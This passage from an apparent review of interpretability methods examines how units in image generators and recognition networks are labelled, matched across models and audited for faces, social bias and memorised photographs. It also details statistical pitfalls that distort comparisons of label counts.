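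The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. This is weak support for the theory, because Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately and any exponent below 1 corresponds to some value of β. They also reproduced the expected exponents in a simulation, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial units, so the simulation shows only that the matching procedure can recover such a pattern, not that trained networks have it. The prediction about cleaner units is a better test because it could fail even if the count rises.

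### Shared units respond to fewer things

For the vision models, Dravid and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether a single visual feature explained a unit's activity, based on the 20 pictures that most activated the unit, with the active regions marked. In larger networks, a higher proportion of the shared units passed this test, and a lower proportion of the other units did. This happened in the diffusion generators as well as in OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

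The judgements are imperfect. When GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new pictures would activate a unit, it was right for 79.2% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. What counts as "one feature" also depends on how broad a concept can be. A unit active on cats and dogs has one concept if "mammal" counts as a concept, and two otherwise. These problems affect the absolute percentages more than the difference between shared and other units.

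For language models, the researchers compared each unit's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. As models grew, the shared units' weights increasingly matched a small set of tokens more strongly than the rest, while the other units' weights stayed close to matching all tokens equally.

In the clearest demonstration, Dravid and colleagues searched the language model Pythia-6.9B for a shared unit whose most activating texts were JavaScript, according to a language model's labels. They used the unit's average activation to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. They used the same rule to choose a unit without a match from the same layer. They then trained GPT-2 further on each unit's selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code, where lower values mean better predictions.

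| Selection method | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| JavaScript unit without a match | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Shared JavaScript unit | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True language labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The unit without a match had a similar label but was also active on PHP and other web code. This shows how much two units with similar labels can differ in precision. But the researchers compared only the strongest example of each kind, so the comparison doesn't show how well a typical shared unit would perform.

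### Comparing two generators

Both studies pair a generator with a recognition network. The vision results that cover three models also include only one generator, so none of the results directly compare what two generators represent.

Two generators could be compared indirectly through a recognition network such as OpenCLIP. If a unit in generator A and a unit in generator B both match the same OpenCLIP unit, they may represent the same thing. But two units that each correlate with a third don't always correlate with each other. If A's unit and B's unit each correlate with the OpenCLIP unit at 0.7 on the same pictures, the correlation between them could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. At 0.9 each, it must be at least 0.62. In practice even these limits don't apply, because each unit is matched using pictures from its own generator.

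Units can be matched more directly between diffusion models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, trained different diffusion models on the same photographs and gave them the same starting noise. With a sampler that adds no further randomness, the models produced nearly identical pictures, even when their architectures and training procedures differed, whereas the GANs they tested did not. Researchers could therefore generate pairs of almost matching pictures with two diffusion models and correlate the units at corresponding noise levels. Zhang and colleagues compared only the pictures, not the units. Their finding also requires the same training data, so this method would not work for one generator trained on kitchens and another trained on churches.

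Text-to-image models can at least receive the same prompts. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 10,000 captions to compare four such models, but it analyses their finished pictures rather than their units. Two models given the same caption can place a sofa on opposite sides of the picture, so correlating their activation maps position by position would miss many matches.

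Olson, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-GAN Auditing*, avoid the need for matching pictures by comparing changes. They look for a direction δ in each GAN's input space and measure its effect with a separate image network F:

$$h = F(G(z + \alpha\delta)) - F(G(z)).$$

Two directions, one from each GAN, count as one common attribute if they have similar effects, such as adding a smile. An attribute belongs to only one GAN if changing it produces pictures that would be unusual for the other. To test the method on a known difference, Olson and colleagues included a GAN trained on faces without glasses, ties or smiles. The method can compare generators trained on different data, such as photographs and cartoons, but it finds attributes of whole generators and does not match their internal units.

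*InstantFusion* (2026) trains small adapters between a shared 32-channel space and four text-to-image models, including FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, so that the models can work together on a picture. Translating between models this way doesn't establish which of their units correspond.

### One dictionary for several models

Matching can also use learned features instead of units. Researchers could train a dictionary for each model and then match the features, but separately trained dictionaries differ even for the same model. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 features jointly on three recognition networks: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT image classifier.

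At each training step, they pick one network i at random and encode its activations $A^{(i)}$ as a short list of active features. A separate decoder for each network then has to reconstruct that network's activations from the same list:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j}\left\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}\!\big(A^{(i)}\big)\,D^{(j)}\right\rVert.$$

$\Psi^{(i)}$ is the encoder for network i, and $D^{(j)}$ is the decoder for network j. Feature 200 therefore has the same number in every network, so no matching is needed afterwards.

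To test whether the networks actually share features, Thasarathan and colleagues first checked whether each feature was active equally often in all three. Over 1,000 features were, while a second group was active mainly in two of the networks. But a feature could be active on 100 patches in each network without any patch in common, so they also measured how often it was active in all three at the same place. Averaged over features, 27% of activations in DINOv2, 33% in ViT and 34% in SigLIP coincided with activations in both other networks. For the 100 or so features that contributed most to the reconstruction, the share was between 50% and 80%.

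They conclude that the most important features are also the most widely shared. Some of this link is automatic, because a feature that is active more often is more likely to be active in several models at once and also contributes more to the reconstruction. A few features were active almost only in DINOv2, including some for lines that converge in the distance and for tilted views.

Between 23% and 38% of the joint dictionary's features had a close counterpart in a dictionary trained on one network alone. Thasarathan and colleagues take this low overlap as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses, but differences in random initialization could explain part of it. Training two dictionaries on DINOv2 alone, with only the initialization changed, would show how much overlap to expect.

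Researchers use a similar tool, the crosscoder, to compare language models. As *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains, a crosscoder combines the activations of both models into one set of features, and each feature has a separate decoder vector for each model. If a feature's vector is long for model A and close to zero for model B, the feature counts as exclusive to A. Training favours shared features because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error more than one that helps reconstruct only one model's.

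The resulting classification can wrongly label features as shared or as exclusive to one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that the standard method overestimates how much two quite different models share. Some of the supposedly shared features had opposite directions in the two models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes features that are classified as exclusive to a chat model although its base model also has them.

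None of these dictionaries includes an image generator. Joint training requires every model's activations on the same input, so a dictionary could include a GAN alongside recognition networks if those networks processed the images it generated, as in unit matching. The obstacle to matching units between two GANs would remain.

### What matching gains and loses

Matching finds units that no concept list covers, and a segmentation model's errors don't affect its results. It is also a stricter test of similarity than a shared label. Two units may both get the label "sofa" even if one is active on armrests and the other on cushions, but they correlate highly only if they are active in the same places in the same pictures.

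Unlike matching, labels can be used to compare generators that have no pictures in common and to describe in words how two models differ. Matching identifies what models share, so its results depend on the choice of the second model. For example, a unit for shading may have a counterpart in DINOv2 but none in a classifier that ignores shading.

A missing match is also hard to interpret. Suppose one network has 65 sofa units, as the living-room generator does, and another has a single unit for all sofas. If two units match only when each is the other's best match, at most one of the 65 can match the single sofa unit, and the rest seem to have no sofa counterpart. Counting matched units would make the networks look very different, although both represent sofas.

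Other matching rules have their own drawbacks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares two. The first matches each dimension to its best partner, even if several dimensions share it, and left 43% of the possible partners unused. The second pairs dimensions one-to-one, which can force together dimensions that have little in common. The choice of rule hardly affected which models appeared most similar to the rest, since the two rankings correlated at 0.984, but it can affect whether a particular unit counts as shared.

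Some matches also depend on the images used to find them. Dravid and colleagues matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 on real photographs and again on generated images. The generated images produced about 93% as many matches, but the overlap between the two sets of pairs was only about 0.8, where 1 means identical sets.

Matching and labelling can be used to check each other. If two units have the same label but don't match on the same pictures, the label may be too broad, or one network may have several similar units. Matching units that both lack a label are good candidates for new entries in the concept list.

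## Auditing generators through labelled units

An audit checks a model's labels for content the model should not encode, such as a private photograph, or for content it should encode but lacks. The search for artifact units was an early audit of a generator. Most later audits start from a specific worry about faces, social bias or copied photographs.

### Face units after training on blurred faces

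Blurring faces before training is one way to protect the people in a photo collection. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues checked whether networks trained on a blurred version of ImageNet still have units for faces. They used MILAN to describe a subset of the convolutional units in 12 such networks and the same units in networks trained on the ordinary photographs. They then selected the descriptions containing "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth" and inspected those units by hand. They used unblurred pictures throughout.

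The ordinary networks had 213 face units, and the networks trained on blurred photographs had 142, a third fewer. Some of the 142 responded mainly, though not only, to women's faces or to Asian faces. It is unclear why blurring did not eliminate face units. A blurred photograph still shows hair and the outline of a head, and ImageNet contains many animal faces, so units that learned from these may also respond to a sharp human face.

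The hand inspection removed false hits, but it could not recover face units that MILAN had described in other words or as vaguely as it described the "sea life" unit. So both counts are probably too low, and the drop of a third is accurate only if MILAN misses face units at the same rate in both groups.

All of these networks were image classifiers. A GAN trained on blurred faces would be harder to audit in this way because the faces in the images it generates would presumably be blurred too. With a diffusion model, researchers can avoid this problem by adding noise to a sharp photograph and recording the units' activations while the model denoises it.

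### Gender, age and race in diffusion models

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, audited two diffusion models for social bias. One was Stable Diffusion. The other, P2, takes no prompt and learned from celebrity portraits. P2 draws about three men for every seven women, which anyone can establish by counting its pictures. Shi and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the network produce the imbalance, and they proceeded in four steps:

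1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck, with 4,096 learned features for P2 and 5,120 for Stable Diffusion, and used the same features at every denoising step.
2. They trained a small classifier to predict gender, age group or race from the bottleneck's activations.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and added up the contributions over 1,000 generated pictures.
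4. They multiplied the activations of the top features by a constant while the model generated new pictures.

The contribution of feature i in step 3 is

$$S_i = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where s holds the activations of all features, s′ is a baseline (zero for P2) and F is the classifier's probability for, say, "male". The formula moves all features gradually from the baseline to their actual values and credits each one with its part of the change in F. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on the way, the contributions add up to 0.4, and a feature that scores 0.1 accounts for a quarter of the rise.

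This selection needs no concept labels. Shi and colleagues named the features afterwards by looking at what changed in the pictures. The features that affected gender included short hair, a moustache and a lowered head. A feature for faces in profile affected both gender and age, because that pose is common in pictures of older men.

They measured imbalance as the distance between the groups' actual shares and equal shares. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, this distance is √2 × |p − 0.5|, so P2's score of 0.226 means a split of about 34 to 66. If every picture showed the same group, the score would be 0.71 for gender, 0.82 for the three age groups and 0.87 for the four racial groups.

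| Generator | Attribute | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | Gender | 0.226 | 0.002 | 33.38 | 31.93 |
| P2 | Age | 0.592 | 0.401 | 33.38 | 31.71 |
| P2 | Race | 0.718 | 0.447 | 33.38 | 33.47 |
| Stable Diffusion | Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 120.06 | 112.83 |
| Stable Diffusion | Age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 120.06 | 99.17 |
| Stable Diffusion | Race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 120.06 | 119.86 |

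The Stable Diffusion figures are averages over prompts for four occupations. Gender came close to an even split in both models, while race remained far from even. Image quality hardly suffered as measured by FID, although FID may also fall because the mix of people moves closer to that in the reference photographs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger edits reduce quality and that they could not identify some racial features precisely. An older method that shifts the whole bottleneck reduced P2's racial imbalance further than editing features did, to 0.317, with a slightly worse FID of 34.61.

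They also compared learned features with ordinary units, using P2 and gender. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between each picture and its original version.

| Adjusted | Chosen by | Imbalance | FID | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.226 | 33.38 | – |
| Units | Highest activation | 0.190 | 34.27 | 0.81 |
| Units | Contribution to the prediction | 0.072 | 41.68 | 0.86 |
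| Features | Highest activation | 0.303 | 32.70 | 0.94 |
| Features | Contribution to the prediction | 0.002 | 31.93 | 0.95 |

Adjusting the right units removed most of the gender imbalance but damaged the pictures, probably because each unit also carries other information. Adjusting the most active features left the pictures largely intact but made the imbalance worse, so features that are active on faces don't necessarily determine their gender.

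The procedure depends on classifiers. A model counts as balanced if a classifier assigns half of its pictures to each gender, and a model can achieve that by drawing more short hair and moustaches. This could produce more men who fit a stereotype, and the imbalance score would not detect the stereotyping.

### Whether a copied photograph sits in a few units

Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training photographs almost exactly when given their original captions. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used 500 captions known to trigger copying to look for the units responsible. They searched the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. They distinguished verbatim copies from template copies, which repeat only part of a photograph, such as its composition.

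Hintersdorf and colleagues found that a verbatim copy depended on a median of 4 units and a template copy on 21. For 28 captions, the copy depended on a single unit. Switching off these units reduced the similarity between verbatim copies and their originals from 0.83 to 0.09, whereas switching off random units left it at 0.80. Ordinary pictures looked about as good as before, even with 750 units off. Two units accounted for 17% of the verbatim copies. One is associated with pictures of people and the other is involved in copying podcast covers, so a unit that helps to reproduce a private photograph may have a harmless label.

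In their own results, about a third of the template copies were exceptions that involved 50 or more units. They also wrote that the units they found trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out.

All five of them took part in the reply, *Finding DoRI*. In it, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether the photographs were gone or only harder to retrieve. They applied two removal methods, NeMo and Wanda (which prunes individual weights), then searched for other text inputs that would bring the photographs back. The table gives the share of memorised photographs that appeared in at least one of ten attempts.

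| Removal method | Original captions | Other text inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The same search failed to reproduce photographs the model had not memorised. This control matters because, with more than ten times the effort, the search can make the model generate almost any picture.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local. Different text inputs for one photograph produced activations that differed about as much as those for different photographs. The two methods also gave different results for which weights to remove, with NeMo identifying relevant weights in four of the seven layers examined and Wanda in all seven. Retraining the entire network worked much better, leaving only 2% of the photographs recoverable without reducing image quality.

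The reply refutes the claim that switching off a few units deletes a photograph. It is weaker evidence that the photograph is spread through the whole network. Both methods choose weights by their activity under a particular text, so they may find the routes from the text to the photograph instead of the place where the network stores it. If there are many routes, blocking one leaves the others open, even if they all lead to the same few layers. Either way, an auditor cannot conclude that the photograph has gone just because the original captions no longer reproduce it.

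### What a missing label leaves open

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a generator of church images represents people. The auditor labels every unit in layer 4 and finds one whose activity coincides with people in the generated images. This supports the claim that the generator represents people, and the auditor can check the label by looking at the regions where the unit is active. The finding holds regardless of what the other 511 units do.

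If no unit gets the label "person", the generator may have no representation of people. But it may also spread the concept over many units or represent people in a different layer, or the segmentation model may fail to recognise small, blurry figures. The scoring rule alone could also exclude a unit whose mask includes every person in every picture. Under the 2020 rule, every unit's mask covers 1% of all pixels. If people cover only 0.03%, that unit's IoU is 0.03/1, or 3%, which is below the 4% cutoff.

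Checking more layers and lowering the cutoff would rule out some of these explanations. But the labels contain no information about how many people the generator should draw, so finding an omission requires a comparison with the training photographs.

### Comparing generated pictures with training photographs

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* without examining units. They ran one segmentation model over 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training photographs and measured the average area of each of 336 object classes in both sets. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences. One trained on kitchens generated too few chairs, and one trained on living rooms left out some coffee tables and ottomans.

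The Fréchet segmentation distance summarises the differences. It applies the FID formula to the pixel counts for each object class instead of the classifier's features.

| Pictures compared with bedroom photographs | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

WGAN-GP, an older GAN, generated too few beds and curtains. StyleGAN corrected this but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. The distance is based on pixel counts, so large objects dominate it, and a generator could omit every small figure and still score well. The list of classes is therefore more useful to an auditor than the distance alone.

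GAN training may itself encourage such omissions. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes one proposed explanation, which is that training tends to minimise the reverse KL divergence between the generator's distribution g and the data's distribution d:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,d) = \sum_x g(x)\log\frac{g(x)}{d(x)}.$$

Suppose 10% of the photographs contain people. A generator that never draws people but otherwise matches the data incurs a penalty of log(1/0.9), or 0.11. If 10% of its pictures instead show a kind of scene that makes up 0.1% of the data, the penalty is 0.37. The penalty is therefore smaller for leaving people out than for drawing them so badly that the result looks like nothing in the data.

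The comparison also reveals objects that the generator draws too rarely, which a list of labels would miss. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data* (2021) started with 1,000 generated pictures of each digit from 0 to 9 and replaced a growing share of the digits 1 to 9 with extra zeros. Standard recall, which measures whether the generated set covers the variety of the real one, did not change until the other digits were gone. With 90% replaced, recall would still be unchanged, although the set would contain about 9,100 zeros and only 100 of each other digit. Similarly, a generator can have a well-labelled person unit and still draw people far less often than they occur in its training photographs.

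A low pixel count could still mean that the generator draws people so badly that the segmentation model fails to detect them. To check, Bau and colleagues took real photographs and searched for the activations r that made the generator's later layers f reproduce each one as closely as possible. With suitable activations, f can produce any image the whole generator can, so if no r makes f draw the person in a photograph, the whole generator can't draw that person either. Large human figures and fences were missing from the reproductions rather than distorted.

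They attribute the missing figures to the generator because the search reached an accuracy above 99% on pictures that the generator had made itself. This is a reasonable inference but not a proof, because a real photograph may be harder for the search to reproduce. A successful reproduction would not show that the generator can draw the person, since f may need activations that the earlier layers never produce. Layer inversion can therefore support only a claim of absence, whereas a unit label can support only a claim of presence.

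Counting objects in samples gives an upper bound on how often something appears, but it can't show that the generator is unable to produce it. If none of 10,000 random pictures contains a person, the true rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. For a GAN that takes only random numbers, this bound covers normal use. For a text-to-image model, it covers only the tested prompts. For example, the photographs that NeMo seemed to have removed came back under different text inputs.

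## How labelling choices and errors distort comparisons

Comparing two generators by their units' labels works only if the labelling isn't biased toward either one. Running the same code on both doesn't guarantee this, because a unit's score also depends on factors such as object size and picture quality, which differ between generators.

### Why large objects lose their labels

Suppose a unit's mask covers a share a of all pixels and a concept covers a share c. Their overlap cannot exceed the smaller of the two, and together they cover at least the larger, so

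$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(a, c)}{\max(a, c)}.$$

The 2020 rule of Bau and colleagues fixes a, the share of the image area where a unit counts as active, at 0.01. No unit can then reach the 4% cutoff for a concept whose share of the area, c, is more than a quarter. If c is just under a quarter, almost all of the unit's active area must overlap the concept. If o is the overlap as a share of the image area, a label requires o/(a + c − o) ≥ 0.04, which means o ≥ 0.04(a + c)/1.04.

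| Concept's share of pixels | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 30% | 0.033 | No label possible |

Suppose two bedroom generators each have 40 units that match beds perfectly. The first learned from close-up photographs, and its beds fill 30% of the picture. The second learned from photographs taken at the door, and its beds fill 15%. The second generator gets 40 bed labels and the first gets none, although some of the first generator's units may be labelled "top of bed" if at least 62% of their mask lies on the top half of the bed. Someone who reads only the counts would wrongly conclude that the first generator has no units for beds.

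Dividing each score by its ceiling does not fully correct this. If a concept covers 30% of the pixels, an average of 30% of an unrelated mask will fall on it by chance, which already gives a score of 0.29 of the ceiling. The 2018 rule avoids the ceiling by letting the mask grow, but larger masks also overlap more by chance. At the least, a comparison should list each concept's share of the pixels in each generator next to the counts, which doesn't require running the segmentation model again.

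### A separate threshold for each layer

*From Colors to Classes*, which labels the units of vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, uses a different rule. It keeps a unit's label only if the unit's similarity score is above the average for its layer. This threshold varies by layer and model. It averages 0.17 for a transformer trained on class labels and 0.21 for DINOv2, so a unit with a score of 0.19 would typically keep its label in the first model and lose it in the second.

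Similarity scores change with the probe images and the word list, so the rule adapts the threshold to the scores. This leaves about the same number of labelled units everywhere, which makes counts of distinct concepts easier to compare. On average, between 309 and 331 of the 768 units in a layer kept their labels, depending on the model.

But when the threshold is set relative to a layer's average score, the number of labelled units gives no information about the layer. If every score in the layer fell by half, the average would too, and the same units would keep their labels. *From Colors to Classes* finds fewer than 100 distinct concepts in early layers and about twice as many in late ones. It argues that less reliable labels can't explain the difference because all layers have a similar number of labelled units, but the threshold produces that similarity whether or not the labels are reliable.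 Labels may in fact be less reliable in early layers, since *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tested several labelling methods on image classifiers and found that labels for lower layers are generally less accurate.

A fixed cutoff, such as the 0.16 that Oikarinen and Weng suggest, would let the number of labelled units vary between layers, but it would depend on the probe images. Reporting results with and without the fixed cutoff would show which findings depend on that choice.

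### Sky labels in a bedroom generator

The segmentation model's outlines match human ones only loosely, and this matters more because its errors affect some generators more than others. The model was trained on photographs and does worse on pictures that look unlike them.

When Bau and colleagues dissected WGAN-GP, an older GAN that Karras and colleagues had trained on bedrooms as a baseline, some of its units received the labels "sky", "ground" and "building". These units were active in distorted pictures, and the segmentation model apparently mistook the distortions for outdoor scenery. Counting distinct concepts would have given the weaker generator credit for concepts that bedrooms rarely contain.

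To fix this, they filter the units by realism. They compute an FID for each unit, as in their search for artifact units, and ignore every unit that scores 55 or higher. This removed the outdoor labels from the WGAN-GP bedrooms.

Bau and colleagues note that the right cutoff for the filter depends on the images being modelled, so 55 may be too strict or too lenient for kitchens. The filter also discards whole units, and more of them in the poorer generator. If it leaves 500 of 512 units in one network and 300 in another, the raw counts of labelled units are no longer directly comparable. The 300 are also the units that were active in the second network's better pictures.

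Segmentation errors can remove correct labels as well as add false ones. Suppose beds cover 10% of the pixels, a unit's mask matches them exactly, and the segmentation model misses half of the bed area in a blurry generator's pictures. The unit's IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, and a weaker unit might fall below the cutoff. Under the 1% rule, the same error lowers the IoU only from 0.10 to 0.09, because the mask is much smaller than the bed and so the overlap and the union both shrink by about half.

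Picture quality confounds comparisons of architectures. In the three versions of the Progressive GAN that Bau and colleagues compared, the number of labelled units rose with picture quality. The increase could have come from better-organised units or from the segmentation model making fewer mistakes on sharper pictures.

A generator that makes better pictures may have more labelled units only because the segmentation model works better on those pictures. To test this, researchers could blur the finished pictures until they are as poor as the other generator's, then segment them again. The activations are computed before the picture, so blurring doesn't change them, and any labels that disappear do so because of the segmentation model. If the better generator still has more labelled units, its advantage is more likely to be real.

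### Photographs and generated pictures as probes

A unit's label also depends on the images used to probe it. One living-room unit was labelled "sofa" based on its top 20 pictures and "ceiling" based on 1,000. When researchers compare a classifier with a generator, they usually label the classifier's units on photographs and the generator's units on its own pictures, so the probe images differ as well as the networks.

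Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, measured how much this can change a classifier's activations. They used photographs to label as many as they could of the 64 units in the last hidden layer of an InceptionV3 scene classifier. For each of 793 test photographs, they then generated two counterparts with the same type of scene and the same listed objects, one from a text prompt alone and the other from a text prompt and the photograph.

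Of the 64 units, 42 were less active on average on pictures generated from the text prompt alone than on the photographs, and 53 were less active on pictures generated with the photograph as a guide. If the kind of image made no difference, we would expect about 32. When a photograph contained the object that a unit was labelled with, the unit was more active on the photograph than on its generated counterpart in 65.7% of cases with the text prompt alone and 74.0% with the photograph as a guide.

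Some of their larger figures are less informative. Among units that were strongly active on a photograph, up to 95.9% were weaker on the generated counterpart. But they had picked these cases because the photograph's activation was unusually high, so almost any second picture would tend to score lower. Another test counted only units that the photograph had activated, so the generated picture could never activate more of them than the photograph did.

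Image quality may account for part of the difference. When Sen Sarma and colleagues compressed and blurred the photographs, strong blur also weakened units, but medium compression and mild blur did not fully reproduce the pattern. The prompts only listed the objects, and Stable Diffusion may have left some out.

Kopf and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction in four ImageNet classifiers. The output unit for a class was more active on pictures generated from the class name than on photographs of that class. Pictures generated from a class name probably show one typical object prominently, while the scene pictures had to include a whole list of objects. So generated pictures don't generally make units less active, but a label that holds on photographs needs checking before anyone applies it to generated pictures.

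A uniform drop in activity would not distort the 2020 comparison of VGG-16 with the kitchen generator, because each unit's threshold adjusts to the images used. A drop that is larger for some concepts than for others could still change which label a unit receives.

### What a longer word list does

A unit's label is the best match on the list, so adding concepts can raise the unit's score but never lower it. The number of labelled units therefore stays the same or grows with every concept added, even if the new concepts are useless. The number of object units, however, can shrink. For example, a unit with an IoU of 0.05 for "cabinet" and 0.07 for "brown" is an object unit on the 2018 list, which has no colours, but a colour unit on the 2020 list, which has 11.

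Vocabulary may also explain part of the growth in distinct concepts from early to later layers that *From Colors to Classes* reports. The early layers contain many colour units, and 19 units in the first layer of one transformer are labelled "green". Across all the models, the labels include 449 words for objects and machines but only 45 for colours, so units that respond to different shades are more likely to share a label than units that respond to different objects. Early layers could look less varied only because common English has fewer words for what they respond to.

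Long lists also produce strange labels. From a list of the 20,000 most common English words, the method assigned 1,450 as labels, including "aaa", "scooby" and "slashdot", all of which scored above their layer's average.

### The best of 1,825 scores

Each unit in the 2020 study competes for a label against 1,825 concepts, which gives chance many opportunities. If an unrelated concept has a probability p of passing the cutoff by luck, the probability that at least one of K concepts does so is

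$$1 - (1 - p)^{K}.$$

| Probability for one concept | Probability that a unit gets some label | False labels expected among 512 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 84% | 430 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 85 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | 9 |

These figures treat the concepts as independent. Many overlap, as a bed does with its own top half, so the true numbers are lower for a given p. Nobody knows p for the generators. It is probably tiny for common concepts, because a mask of 1% would have to reach at least four times its chance overlap across many pictures. The risk of a chance match is greater for rare concepts. If a concept appears in five of 1,000 pictures, a unit that happens to be active in the right part of two or three of them may score well.

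A shuffling test would measure the problem directly:

1. Keep each unit's masks, but pair them with the segmentations of other pictures from the same generator.
2. Compute the IoU with every concept and record the highest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep the unit's original label only if its score beats 99% of the recorded ones.

About five of 512 unrelated units would still pass the shuffling test, but the error rate would be known and the same for every generator. The test would also reject a unit that is active along the top of every picture and gets the label "ceiling", since its score would stay high after shuffling. It would accept a flawless unit for a concept that fills 30% of the image, because that unit's score of 0.033, though below the fixed cutoff, is more than three times the 0.01 it would reach by chance.

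A second test checks whether the labels depend on the units. It multiplies the layer's activations at every position by a random rotation, which turns each unit into a mixture of all the units but loses no information. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that the 2017 work on classifiers found less agreement with concepts after such rotations. A fair comparison of generators would subtract from each network's count the number of labels that remain after rotation.

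Choosing and scoring a label on the same pictures also inflates its score, because the label that scores highest in 1,825 comparisons does so partly by chance. Oikarinen and colleagues advise evaluating labels on data that was not used to choose them. This is easy with a generator, since new random inputs produce new pictures.

Such a check rejected one of 25 labels in the scene classifier of Sen Sarma and colleagues, the label "skyscraper" for unit 41. 80% of skyscraper images from the web activated the unit, enough to pass the first criterion. But 70% of the other images also activated it, and a statistical test found no reliable difference in activity between the two groups (p = 0.16).

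### One training run per variant

The architecture comparison reported 40% more concept types after one change and 19% more labelled units after another. Each figure appears to come from one trained network per variant, so it is impossible to tell how much the counts would vary between training runs of the same variant.

Suppose the number of labelled units varies between runs with a standard deviation s. With n runs of each variant, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

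$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Suppose two generators have counts of 100 and 119, and the standard deviation between training runs, s, is 10. With one run each, the standard error of the difference is 14, so a difference of 19 could easily be due to chance. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 6.3, and the same difference is three standard errors. The AlexNets retrained in 2017 had similar counts each time, which suggests that s may be small, but they were classifiers, so this may not hold for generators.

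Generating more pictures from the same two networks makes each network's count more precise but doesn't show what another training run would give. Treating the 512 units as independent observations is also wrong, because they were all trained together in one network. The living-room generator has 65 sofa units, but a different random start might have produced 40 or 90. Studies of learned features require training several dictionaries as well as several generators, because dictionaries also vary with their own random seed.

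### Measures that overlook a wrong label

Researchers can also score the labels and compare the scores between networks, as long as the score falls when a label is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 measures through their deletion and addition tests, and five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), the F1 score and IoU. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

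Most failures come from rare concepts. The table uses an example of 10,000 pictures, exactly ten of which contain a concept, and a unit whose activation is 1 on those ten and 0 on the rest. It shows how six measures change when half of the concept's labels are missing or when ten other pictures are wrongly labelled as containing it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive picture ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.

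| Measure | Correct marks | Half deleted | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share of active pictures that have a mark | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AUC, predicting activity from marks | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| AUC, predicting marks from activity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Difference in mean activation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the lower rows, the thousands of pictures with neither activity nor a mark outweigh the few that have either. The third measure, which people use when they rate a label by a unit's most active pictures, leaves out inactive pictures.

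The way inputs are sampled can make a good measure less reliable. Bills and colleagues scored their descriptions of GPT-2 units by correlation on a mixture of highly activating and random texts. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled half of the inputs from the most active 0.2%, correlation dropped for only 60% of units after the wrong marks were added, compared with nearly all units under ordinary sampling. Cosine similarity passes the tests, but adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes it.

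*CoSy* evaluates free-text labels, for which no marked pictures exist. Kopf and colleagues prompt a text-to-image model with the label, run the generated pictures through the network under study, and compare the unit's activation on them with its activation on a control set of photographs. One score is the AUC for telling generated pictures from controls by activation. The other is the difference in mean activation divided by the spread on the controls. For output units of ResNet18, whose correct labels are known, the average AUC was 0.98 with the correct label and 0.47 with a random one.

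That check shows that *CoSy* can reject a completely wrong label, but it detects labels that are too narrow less reliably. If a unit responds to all dogs and its label is "poodle", the generated poodles will activate it strongly, and the other dogs among the control photographs will barely lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the controls, which may contain the concept without being marked as containing it. They suggest using generated pictures to test whether the concept activates the unit and ordinary pictures to test whether the unit's activity implies the concept, then combining the two results into an F1 score.

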